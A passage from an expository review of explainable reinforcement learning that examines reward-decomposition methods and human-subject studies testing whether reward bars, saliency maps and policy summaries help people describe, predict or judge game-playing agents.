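A 60% chance of dropping off a passenger for a reward of 20, for example, contributes 12 to the expected reward. Each forecast is for a particular reward component at a particular time.

The method learns these forecasts indirectly, by estimating the discounted total reward up to each step and subtracting each total from the next. If γ = 0.9 and the totals up to steps 1 and 2 are 2 and 10.1, step 2 contributes 8.1, so its undiscounted reward is 8.1 / 0.81 = 10. The method can learn the totals from exploratory moves, so it can also forecast the rewards that would follow an action the agent would normally reject.

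Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that earns 10 for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The forecasts revealed the fuel level at which the policy switches to refueling first. In one state with 10 units of fuel, they put the pickup at steps 4 to 5 and the drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, the taxi was likely to refuel first, and the forecast pickup moved to about step 18.

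In another state, the agent preferred driving south, straight to the passenger, to driving east. The forecast for driving south included about a 50% chance of running out of fuel. A single Q-value would not have shown this risk, and a designer who knew of the risk might increase the penalty for running out.

The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, and the forecasts' average squared errors were below 0.001. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest error in a single forecast averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for the agent's own actions, depending on the event, and reached 0.78 for rejected ones. So most forecasts were accurate, but a comparison with a rejected action could occasionally be badly wrong.

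The method also leaves out all rewards after its last step. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after 30 steps make up at most about 4% of the largest possible return, but with 0.99 they can make up to 74%. TRD includes these later rewards by using one output for all of them.

### Learning the components

Lu and colleagues' Gopher agent had to learn its reward components from the total reward alone. This is difficult because many splits add up to the same total. One component can even equal the whole reward while the other is always zero.

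The R-Mask method learns several masks, each of which lets through some of the features the network extracts from the screen. The features that pass each mask predict one part of the reward, and the parts must add up to the total reward. Training also favours masks that let little through and overlap little. A person then has to look at the results and name the parts.

R-Mask also needs some human judgement in advance. The researchers decided that the displayed score was irrelevant and trained the network so that its features would hardly change when the score was altered. This discourages a new agent from using the score but can't show whether an existing agent uses it.

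The masks were tested by measuring how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked features as from the full state. The choices matched 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so the masks must have left out something that mattered to many decisions. When training no longer favoured small, separate masks, the match in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%, but those masks let nearly everything through. Ms. Pac-Man is a hard case because its rewards depend on each other. For example, eating an energy pill earns a reward and also makes the ghosts edible.

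### Robots and explanations in words

Small robot movements are hard to explain because one movement can serve several goals. An arm moving left towards a group of objects could be reaching for any of them. Lu, Zhao and colleagues therefore had their simulated arm choose a point in the camera image, and a built-in routine picked up whatever was there. For each point, the agent learned one Q-value for the object's shape and another for its colour. It was supposed to pick up cubes rather than bowls and to favour colours towards the purple end of the rainbow. It made the best available choice about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for an agent that learned only the total Q-value.

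In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one.

| Component | Blue cube | Red cube | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.557 | 0.017 | +0.540 |
| Shape | 0.516 | 0.745 | −0.229 |
| Total | 1.073 | 0.762 | +0.311 |

The arm chose the blue cube because of its colour. The shape component was 0.229 higher for the red cube, which might reflect how likely each grasp was to succeed, what the arm was expected to pick up later, or an error in the estimates. The difference doesn't show that the arm preferred the red cube's shape, because both objects are cubes.

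The researchers used templates to turn such numbers into sentences, and also gave the numbers to ChatGPT so that people could ask questions. ChatGPT correctly answered that the blue cube's colour outweighed its lower shape value. However, the prompt printed in the paper contains two arithmetic errors. It gives the shape difference above as −0.279, and it gives a difference of +0.09 as −0.09 in a comparison with another blue cube. ChatGPT's answers didn't mention either error.

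Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to do the splitting too. When a user asks what an agent expects to gain, one model rewrites the program code of the reward function so that it returns separate parts. Other models check the code and suggest repairs. The test case was a system of four connected water tanks, in which the agent controls two pumps to keep two of the tanks at set levels. The reward is

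r = −(100e₁² + 100e₂² + c²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two water levels, and c is the size of the change in the pump settings. With errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and a change of 0.5, the parts are −1, −4 and −0.25. This reward is easy to split because its formula is already a sum of three named terms.

The system runs the policy forward in a simulator and records each part of the reward, instead of training new value functions. This works on an agent that somebody else has already trained, provided a simulator exists. The results show what the policy would earn in the simulator, whereas reward bars show what the agent predicted. If the agent chose an action because of a mistaken prediction, the simulation would not show the mistake.

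Using GPT-4.1 with a few examples in the prompt, the system matched 97.5% of test questions to the right type of explanation, but this doesn't measure whether the model splits rewards correctly. Checking that the parts add up to the original reward would catch some errors, but it would miss a split that adds up and has misleading labels.

### Using components to design agents

Designers can use component values to find out why training is going badly. MacGlashan and colleagues developed SAC-D, which adapts reward decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as engine thrust. In SAC, the critic estimates Q-values, and training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimates. SAC-D gives the critic one output per kind of reward. The components therefore show what the actor learned from, but the actor doesn't use them to choose actions during play.

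SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because estimates tend to be too high. The obvious way to split SAC's estimates into components, taking the lower value of each component separately, made it perform worse. Suppose one critic's components are 5 and −1 (total 4) and the other's are 3 and 2 (total 5). This method gives 3 and −1, a total of 2, which is lower than either critic's total. The problem resembles HRA's inconsistency, but with values that are too low. SAC-D instead takes every component from the critic with the lower total. With this change and a technique for reducing conflicts between the components' updates, it slightly outperformed SAC overall on eight simulated tasks.

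A large component doesn't necessarily affect the choice of action. If a car's comfort value is 50 at every steering angle and its collision value ranges from 1 to 3, only the collision value gives it a reason to steer. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much removing it would change the direction in which training pushes the action:

influence of i = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖ = λ ‖wᵢ∇Qᵢ‖

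The gradients are taken with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, wᵢ is the component's weight, and λ is a step size. The second form follows because the total and Q₋ᵢ differ by wᵢQᵢ. Like a gradient saliency map, this measure covers only small changes. At an action where the total peaks, the components' slopes cancel out, so with only two components, each would have exactly half the influence regardless of its importance to the task.

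In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training. Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their explanations of single decisions. The influence measure averages over many states but, like those explanations, can't show how the agent would behave without the shaping rewards.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested one of their diagnoses by changing the training. A simulated two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles, but early in training it tended to stand still. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, which suggested that the penalty was preventing exploration. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Across ten runs, the robots made significantly more progress early in training. Robots trained without this change also learned to walk eventually,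 so the benefit was faster learning.

### Changing behaviour by reweighting components

If an agent chooses actions by adding up components, changing their weights can change its behaviour without further training. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, tried this in Coup, a card game in which players often lie about the cards they hold. They separated four kinds of reward: winning the game (10), and successfully lying, catching an opponent's lie, or tempting an opponent into a false accusation (1 each). The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

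Σ_k m_k Q_k(s, a)

The list of weights m is the strategy mask. An agent trained with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else still learned a Q-value for lying, but ignored it when choosing actions. Suppose a lie has a winning value of 4.3 and a lying value of 1, while an honest move has values of 4.0 and 0.2. The agent lies, because 4.3 is more than 4.0. If the weight on lying becomes −1, the totals are 3.3 and 3.8, and the agent makes the honest move.

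Keane and colleagues varied this weight from −5 to 5 after training and played 5,000 games at each setting. With negative weights, lying fell to nearly zero and the agent won almost as often as before. With a weight of 1, it lied up to 70% of the time and won less often. When they updated the mix of opponents to include more that were difficult for each version, win rates were lower but the pattern was similar.

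This is good evidence that the lying component tracks lying, but it doesn't explain why the original agent lied. That agent gave lying no weight and lied only because it expected lies to help it win. If its designers had made winning the only component, its bars would have shown a higher chance of winning for the lie, but not that the lie was dishonest. Reward components describe what an agent gains, so they show an undesirable method only if a designer thought of it in advance and gave it a component.

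Also, despite its broader name, the component counts only successful lies, so a negative weight does little to discourage a lie that will probably fail. As in the football example, the component values still describe the old policy, so an honest move may lose points for future lies that the reweighted agent would never tell.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with this by giving the agent the weights as an input during training. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, the agent learns to give the first objective three times as much weight as the second. *TREX* (2026) explains such agents after training by measuring how much each learned behaviour contributes to each objective under a given set of weights.

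## Do the explanations help people describe and predict an agent?

A designer who reweights an agent's components already knows a good deal about how the agent works. Passengers and operators usually don't, and only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them. Psychologists call a person's understanding of how something works a mental model. Researchers can measure it by asking people to describe how the agent decides, or by asking them to predict what it will do next. (Asking people to choose between agents or to name an agent's goal tests something else again.)

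Anderson and colleagues used both measures to test saliency maps and reward bars, separately and together, on people with no training in AI. They published a fuller analysis of the same experiment a year later in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020).

### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

The researchers built their own game because commercial strategy games offer so many possible moves that viewers miss the important ones. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant holds one object, such as a fort, a city or another tank, and the agent must attack one of the four. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies, and loses points when it or a friendly object is damaged. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

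The agent learned separate reward components for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, which makes six in total. With four possible targets, a full set has 24 reward bars.

The researchers made the saliency maps by changing one property of one object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or a big fort into a small one, and recording how much the Q-value changed. They made a separate map for each of five properties, including health and size. Changing objects this way mostly produces situations that could occur in the game, which avoids some of the problems with blurring.

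The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. There were four groups: 31 people saw no explanations, 31 saw saliency maps, 32 saw reward bars and 30 saw both.

All participants watched the same agent make the same 14 decisions. At each one, they first saw the map without any explanation, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote why. They then saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation of it. After the last decision, they described the agent's method in their own words.

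An explanation in this experiment could therefore help only with later decisions. Showing the reward bars first would have given the answer away, since the agent attacks whichever object has the highest total. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation in words, and then predicted the same action again. They were significantly more accurate with the explanations, which did about as well as ones written by human experts. This tests whether people can apply an explanation to the decision it explains, while the strategy game tests whether they learn something they can apply to new decisions.

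### Describing the agent

The researchers scored each description against four ideas worth 25 points each:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets.

Answers earned small bonuses for subtler observations and lost points for mistakes. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed about 90% of the time. One of them then scored the rest.

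| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The benefit of reward bars was significant. Average scores were also higher with saliency maps, but that difference was not significant. The published figures imply that people with both explanations scored about 23 points more on average than people with neither, which is nearly the value of one of the four ideas. Scores within the groups varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 points.

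Anderson and colleagues say that people needed both saliency maps and reward bars to do significantly better than people with no explanation. This doesn't show that the combination was better than reward bars alone, and they don't report comparing the two directly. They also assigned explanations to whole sessions of up to six people rather than to individuals. If people in the same session had anything else in common, such as a clearer tutorial, the p-values are somewhat too low.

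The scoring is also a problem because the four ideas describe what the designers wanted the agent to do, and nobody had shown by intervention that the agent actually chose its actions that way. The first two ideas are also true of almost any trained agent. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which display the score the agent expects. One of them explained that "whichever overall value is greater will be the action that the agent takes". This is correct and earns credit, but it doesn't help anyone work out which object has the greater value. Some of the benefit of reward bars may therefore have come from giving people the right vocabulary.

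Saliency maps seemed to help people notice a different behavior, that the agent was reckless when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen saliency maps. This is weak evidence, because about half of all participants had seen the maps, so 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

Among people who had not seen reward bars, those with more experience of strategy games tended to describe the agent better. The correlation was 0.44 in the group with no explanations and 0.31 in the group with only saliency maps, but −0.02 with only reward bars and −0.19 with both. Perhaps the bars gave newcomers information that experienced players could work out for themselves. These correlations are rough because the groups were small.

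### The penalties that never came

The agent's reward bars showed the "paranoia" mentioned earlier. It still predicted heavy penalties for random attacks on friends, although it had stopped making them after training. This was a useful test because people most need an explanation when the agent has a fault.

Only eight participants described the paranoia, and all eight were among the 62 who had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. The result is unsurprising, because people can't tell from the agent's moves alone what penalties it predicts. One of the eight wrote that the agent seemed afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to damage its own side.

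The participant with the highest description score, who had seen both explanations, suggested that the paranoia was shaping the agent's choices. According to this participant, the agent put a positive value on its own destruction because staying alive would eventually mean attacking its allies. It therefore attacked the largest and healthiest fort to take the most damage.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis. A predicted penalty that was the same for all four targets would cancel out when the agent compared them, so the penalty would affect the agent's choice only if it were larger for the attacks that left the agent alive for longer. Retraining the agent with drQ, which leaves exploration out of the values, and comparing the two agents' choices would help test this hypothesis.

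The other 54 people who saw the bars did not describe the fault. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, so someone who trusted them would have expected the agent to do a lot of damage to its own side. Some people may have noticed the mismatch without writing it down, since the count comes from one open question at the end. Even so, showing a faulty value was not enough for most people to recognise the fault.

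### Predicting the next attack

A person guessing at random among four objects would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy varied enormously between decisions, and no group clearly improved as the session went on. (Everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so harder decisions later on could have hidden some learning.)

| Decisions | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | At 3 and 5, only one enemy was on the map | At least 75% correct without any explanation |
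| 6, 9, 11 | No common feature reported | People with both explanations did worst, and people with neither did best |
| 3, 4, 7 | An enemy tank was on the map | The two groups with reward bars did better than the two without |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | Every group was at or below chance |

The tank decisions are the best evidence that reward bars helped people predict the agent's actions. At decision 4, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected the agent to attack the tank, either to protect the city or because the tank was weak. The agent attacked a fort instead. It never attacked a tank if there was another enemy on the map. None of its six reward types was for damaging or destroying a tank, which may be why the bars made this pattern easier to see.

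But the advantage was small in practice. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and about 13 of them had seen reward bars. Even the groups with reward bars did no better than chance at decisions 4 and 7. Those groups also outperformed the others at decision 3, but the tank was the only enemy there, and most people without explanations also got the answer right.

At decision 10, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. The group that saw both explanations did best, but no better than chance. Some who answered correctly combined the two, reasoning that the agent would choose a target that let it earn enough reward without losing too much health. The researchers suggest that people needed the saliency maps here to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

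They also suggest that people with both explanations did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11 because they had too much information to process. This is plausible, but the prediction results are weak evidence for it. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance, and this group came last three times.

The reasons people gave for their predictions show that many tried to imagine what the explanation of the next move would look like, for example by guessing which object would have the tallest bar. People who saw only reward bars did this 3.5 times on average over the 14 decisions, compared with once for people who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both did it 3.3 times, and 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the bars.

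The group with only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the others, in 9.1 decisions on average compared with 11.6 for people with no explanations. This is a drawback of imagining the bar chart, because the clues to how tall the bars will be are on the map.

### The effort of using the explanations

After the experiment, participants filled out a standard questionnaire about how demanding it had been. People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than people who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The difference was about half a standard deviation.

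People with both explanations also exceeded the time limit more often, 17 times compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The limit was 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. At every decision, the two explanations together added more time than the sum of what each added alone. One person in this group complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

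Part of this burden came from the screen's design. People who saw only saliency maps had one row of them, for the action the agent chose, while people with both explanations had four rows, one for each possible action. Because the second group had extra maps as well as reward bars, the experiment can't show how demanding a simpler combination would be. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for an explanation when they want one, since several of the decisions were easy without help.

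### Giving credit for near misses

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong loses information. Someone who predicts the agent's second choice understands the agent better than someone who predicts its last choice, but both score zero. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the predictions from the strategy game to see whether partial credit would reveal a difference between the groups.

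They measured each error in two ways. The loss in value is the Q-value of the agent's action minus the Q-value of the action the person predicted. The loss in rank is the number of places between the two actions when all actions are ranked by Q-value. At the first decision, the Q-values were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Predicting the second-best action loses 31 − (−28) = 59 in value and one place in rank. Predicting the third-best loses 315 in value but only two places in rank, so it is a far worse mistake when measured by value.

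Neither measure showed a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.59 for rank and 0.87 for value). Koujalgi and colleagues also built a statistical model of people's predictions, based on the explanation they saw and features of the map, such as whether it contained an enemy tank. They then simplified the model by removing the least useful information first, which was the type of explanation.

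This makes it unlikely that the explanations had a large overall effect on prediction in this experiment, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Four of the 14 decisions were so easy that most people needed no help, and on another four every group scored at or below chance, so only the remaining six could show much difference between the groups. The loss in value is also calculated from the agent's Q-values, which included the inflated penalties for harming its own side, so it is an imperfect measure of how good a guess was.

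The researchers used the same approach in a new experiment, asking 86 people to predict the moves of an agent playing a version of noughts and crosses. The board had 36 squares, and a player needed four in a row to win. The explanations were three kinds of chart showing how the agent scored each square. Each person saw none, one, two or all three.

Participants made only four predictions. Ten people got the first one right and three got each of the next two right, while about nine in ten got the last one right because it was a winning move. The groups did not differ significantly when answers were scored as right or wrong.

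Scoring the predictions with partial credit revealed one difference between the groups. At the first prediction, people who saw one particular pair of charts chose squares that the agent ranked about 15 places below its own choice, compared with about 11 places for people who saw no charts (p = 0.042 for the comparison of all eight groups). That pair of charts may have misled people, but a single result just below 0.05, among several predictions and measures, could easily be due to chance.

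### Object maps in Ms. Pac-Man

A saliency map might be more useful for predicting the decision it was made for than for predicting later ones. Iyer and colleagues tested this on 40 people, using the object saliency maps described earlier, which score each object by how much removing it changes the Q-value of the agent's action.

The first task tested whether people could match saliency maps to gameplay. Participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice, saw three saliency maps, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. When the maps came from a different clip, Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze in both clips but moved differently. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so more practice might have helped further.

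In the prediction task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same frames. Over ten clips, the saliency group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

The averages hide large differences between clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might. The pellets below stood out on the saliency maps, and 60% of the people who saw those maps correctly predicted that it would go down. People who saw maps also did better on one other clip, and people who saw screenshots did better on a third. Which group did better varied significantly from clip to clip (p = 0.005),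 so the variation was probably not just noise, but ten clips are too few to show when a map helps.

The experiment also gave each group either saliency maps or screenshots, though people would normally have both. The maps didn't show the walls of the maze or make clear what each object was, but the screenshots did. Equal accuracy might therefore mean that the maps added useful information that made up for what they left out. A third group with both screenshots and maps would have shown whether the maps add anything to an ordinary view of the game.

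### Chess players with hints

The most striking benefit of a saliency map in these experiments comes from a study in which people solved chess puzzles rather than predicted an agent's behavior. Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, gave 15 puzzles to 40 strong amateur players, rated between 1600 and 2000. The players had to find the best move in each puzzle, which came either without a map or with one of three kinds of saliency map.

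| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 |
| Squared change, as in the blur method | 40.84% | 71.0 |
| Drop in the chosen action's Q-value, as in the object method | 24.60% | 102.3 |

Players with SARFA maps solved more puzzles and were faster. Players with either of the other maps solved fewer than players with no map. The paper's text describes the maps in the last row as slightly better than no map, but its numbers contradict this. Puri and colleagues observed that the squared-change maps often confused players by marking pieces irrelevant to the tactic. The paper reports no significance tests or margins of error, but the differences are large.

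These results show that a map can help or hinder someone solving a problem, but not that it helped anyone understand Stockfish, the program that chose the moves. A SARFA map marks the pieces that support the program's move, so in a puzzle with one correct answer it works as a hint. A chess teacher could mark the same pieces without knowing anything about Stockfish, and players would probably benefit just as much. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) therefore classify the study as a test of how well people complete a task with an agent's support, which they separate from tests of whether people can predict an agent.

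Puri and colleagues also compared their maps with the pieces that three expert players had marked as important in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the experts' choices best. Like agreement with human gaze, agreement with experts measures whether a map is plausible. The match may explain why the maps made good hints, since players need to find the pieces that matter to a human solution.

### Why a good description may not give a good prediction

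In the strategy game, reward bars improved people's descriptions but had no clear overall effect on their predictions. At decision 6, for example, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One participant with no explanations predicted this and gave the target's low health as the reason. A participant with both explanations predicted a different target, partly because they thought the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points).

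Yet descriptions earned points for saying that the agent prefers healthy targets and lost points for saying that it picks off weak ones, even though the second rule predicts this decision correctly and the first does not. The agent may well prefer healthy targets in general and make exceptions. To predict it, people need to know when the exceptions occur, and a short description can leave that out.

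A person can also predict well using a wrong description of the mechanism, as in the example of the car that slowed down for speed-limit signs rather than for schools. So neither measure shows that people understand what the agent relies on, unless the test includes situations where different explanations of its behaviour lead to different predictions.

Whether people can predict a system may depend more on the system than on the explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people studied posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Nobody received an explanation. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it roughly as they would, even if it used a large language model. When any of these conditions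 failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted words.

The algorithms ranked social media posts and were not reinforcement learning agents, but the same idea would fit the strategy game. People did well when the agent attacked the only enemy on the map, as they would have done themselves. They did badly when it ignored a tank that was threatening a city, or chose a target of middling strength. An explanation would be most valuable in those cases, but it would have to give people a concept they could apply to the next map. A set of numbers for the previous map may not do that.

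### One agent and a handful of decisions

Each experiment on describing or predicting a reinforcement learning agent tested only one agent, so the p-values account for variation among people but not among agents. If the strategy game's agent had learned with drQ, for example, its bars would not have contained the misleading penalties, and people might have used them more successfully. An agent with dozens of reward types, on the other hand, might have overwhelmed all the participants.

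The small number of decisions is also a serious limit. With about 31 people in each group, a difference in accuracy between two groups on a single decision has to be roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Averaging over many decisions would detect smaller effects, but 14 decisions are too few to average reliably when they range from obvious to baffling. Gyevnar and Towers add that a single action may reveal little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal.

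Newer studies can be small too. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people each used one decision tree to work out which action it would choose in four situations from Ms. Pac-Man. This can show whether people can follow the tree's branches. To show that they had learned how the tree plays, the researchers would have to take it away and ask for predictions in new situations.

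## Can people use the explanations to spot a faulty agent or recognise its goal?

A person deciding whether to use an agent may only need to tell whether it is faulty, or to recognise the goal it learned in training, rather than predict each of its moves. Most experiments on these tasks compare several agents that differ in a known way, so they avoid one weakness of the prediction experiments, which each tested a single agent.

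### The green dots in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University about two Breakout agents from their hint-pixel experiment. One agent had learned to read the hints, and the other, the control, had seen only random hints. The students answered questions after watching ordinary videos of both agents, and again after watching the same videos with saliency maps. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy.

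| Answer | Ordinary videos | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. After the ordinary videos, 21 students thought the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, but after the maps, 21 said it used the hint pixels. Students generally said they changed their minds because this agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

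The survey had no separate control group, and everyone saw the ordinary videos first. Some students might have changed their answers because they were watching a second time, or because they assumed the researchers had added the maps for a reason. A group that watched the ordinary videos twice would have shown how much of the change came from the maps.

The planted fault was also unusually easy to see, yet 13 of the 31 students chose the hint-reading agent or could not tell.

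### Policy summaries with and without saliency maps

What people learn from a video depends on which moments it shows. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) summarises an agent's policy with short clips around states where its Q-values for different actions are far apart. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tests whether saliency maps add anything to such a summary.

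Three Ms. Pac-Man agents were trained with different rewards. The first had the game's usual reward, the second earned reward only for eating power pills, and the third had the usual reward plus a penalty of 100 for getting caught by a ghost. The 133 participants, recruited online, saw five-clip summaries of the agents' play. For about half of them, the clips were chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates, and for the rest, at random. Within each half, one group saw plain clips and the other saw clips overlaid with saliency maps made by relevance propagation.

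Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which of the two they would want to play on their behalf. The right answer was the agent with the higher average game score.

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips picked the important objects significantly better than people who saw random clips. Among people who saw no maps, those with HIGHLIGHTS clips also chose the better agent significantly more often. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. People tended to write better descriptions when they saw maps on HIGHLIGHTS clips, and maps on random clips seemed to help people choose the better agent, but both were only trends.

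The trend in the descriptions is hard to interpret. People who saw maps were more likely to write that the agent used Pac-Man's position, which raised their scores. Two of the researchers who trained the agents wrote the model answers used for scoring. A higher score therefore shows agreement with the researchers, who had not used interventions to test what the agents relied on.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant did not know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the whole board or one that concentrated on a small area. The doubt is reasonable because a map doesn't show whether an agent plays well or badly by attending to something. Huber and colleagues add that viewers may struggle to follow a map that changes throughout a video.

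### Reward bars and an agent's priorities

Some of the same researchers then replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two online studies, one with a simulated motorway and the other with Ms. Pac-Man. After excluding people who failed an attention question or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants in the first study and 159 in the second.

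The agents in each study differed in how they were rewarded. On the motorway, for example, Fast and Furious earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane, while the Good Citizen earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same things. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

As in the earlier study, half the participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and half saw moments chosen at random. Participants without reward bars watched short videos of these moments, while those with reward bars saw a still image of each moment with a chart beneath it.

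The reward bars helped in both studies. On the motorway, each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.018. In Ms. Pac-Man, all four comparisons had p-values below 0.001. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped people without bars in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway, where the agents had fewer distinct ways to behave. For people with bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips made no significant difference overall.

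Septon and colleagues suggest that combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the Fast and Furious agent, 55% of people shown both correctly ranked speeding up above changing lanes, compared with 44% of people shown bars on random moments, but the margins of error overlap a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, one agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. At most 31% of any group got this right, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

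The Ms. Pac-Man result is also partly circular. The researchers determined what these agents preferred by watching them play several games and looking at their Q-values, which are the numbers the bars display. People who read the chart correctly would therefore tend to give the answer marked as correct. The motorway study is less open to this objection because the size of each reward was set in advance, but the benefit of the bars was less clear in that study.

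The agents in both studies learned with HRA, so their bars may have included reward that the agents would never collect, like the gold in CliffWorld.

### Why the bars did better than the saliency maps

The simplest reason is that the bars show the answer almost directly. When people are asked whether an agent prioritises pills or ghosts, a tall bar for pills beside a short one for ghosts needs little interpretation. If a saliency map marks a ghost, the viewer still has to work out whether the agent is trying to eat it or avoid it. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favoured reward decomposition.

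They give two further reasons. The first is that reward components are part of the agent's own calculation, while a saliency map comes from a separate analysis and may not reflect that calculation accurately. The second is that they had learned from the earlier study to use still images, which are easier to study than moving maps. The experiments provide no separate evidence for either reason, because no group could compare an accurate map with an inaccurate one, or a still map with a moving one.

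The two studies also used different questions and different agents, so they do not compare maps and bars directly. Maps would probably have the advantage instead on a question such as whether an agent relies on hint pixels, because reward bars don't show which part of the screen an agent uses.

### Recognising one of four goals

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested four kinds of explanation on the same agents and the same people. They trained a Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals:

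- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants, recruited online, answered four questions with each kind of explanation. In each question they saw a moment from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, then chose that agent's goal from the list. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, after each set of four, how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

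The first of the four explanations was a video of the agent continuing to play from a similar moment in its training. The second used Temporal Reward Decomposition to describe and plot the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a SARFA saliency map, which marks what supports the agent's choice of action, and the fourth was a sentence stating the agent's next action.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Understanding, from 1 to 5 |
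|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over time | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

(Confident answers are those that people marked "confident" or "very confident".)

Only the training clips raised accuracy clearly above chance for every goal. With the clips, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right. With SARFA maps, five did, the number expected from guessing.

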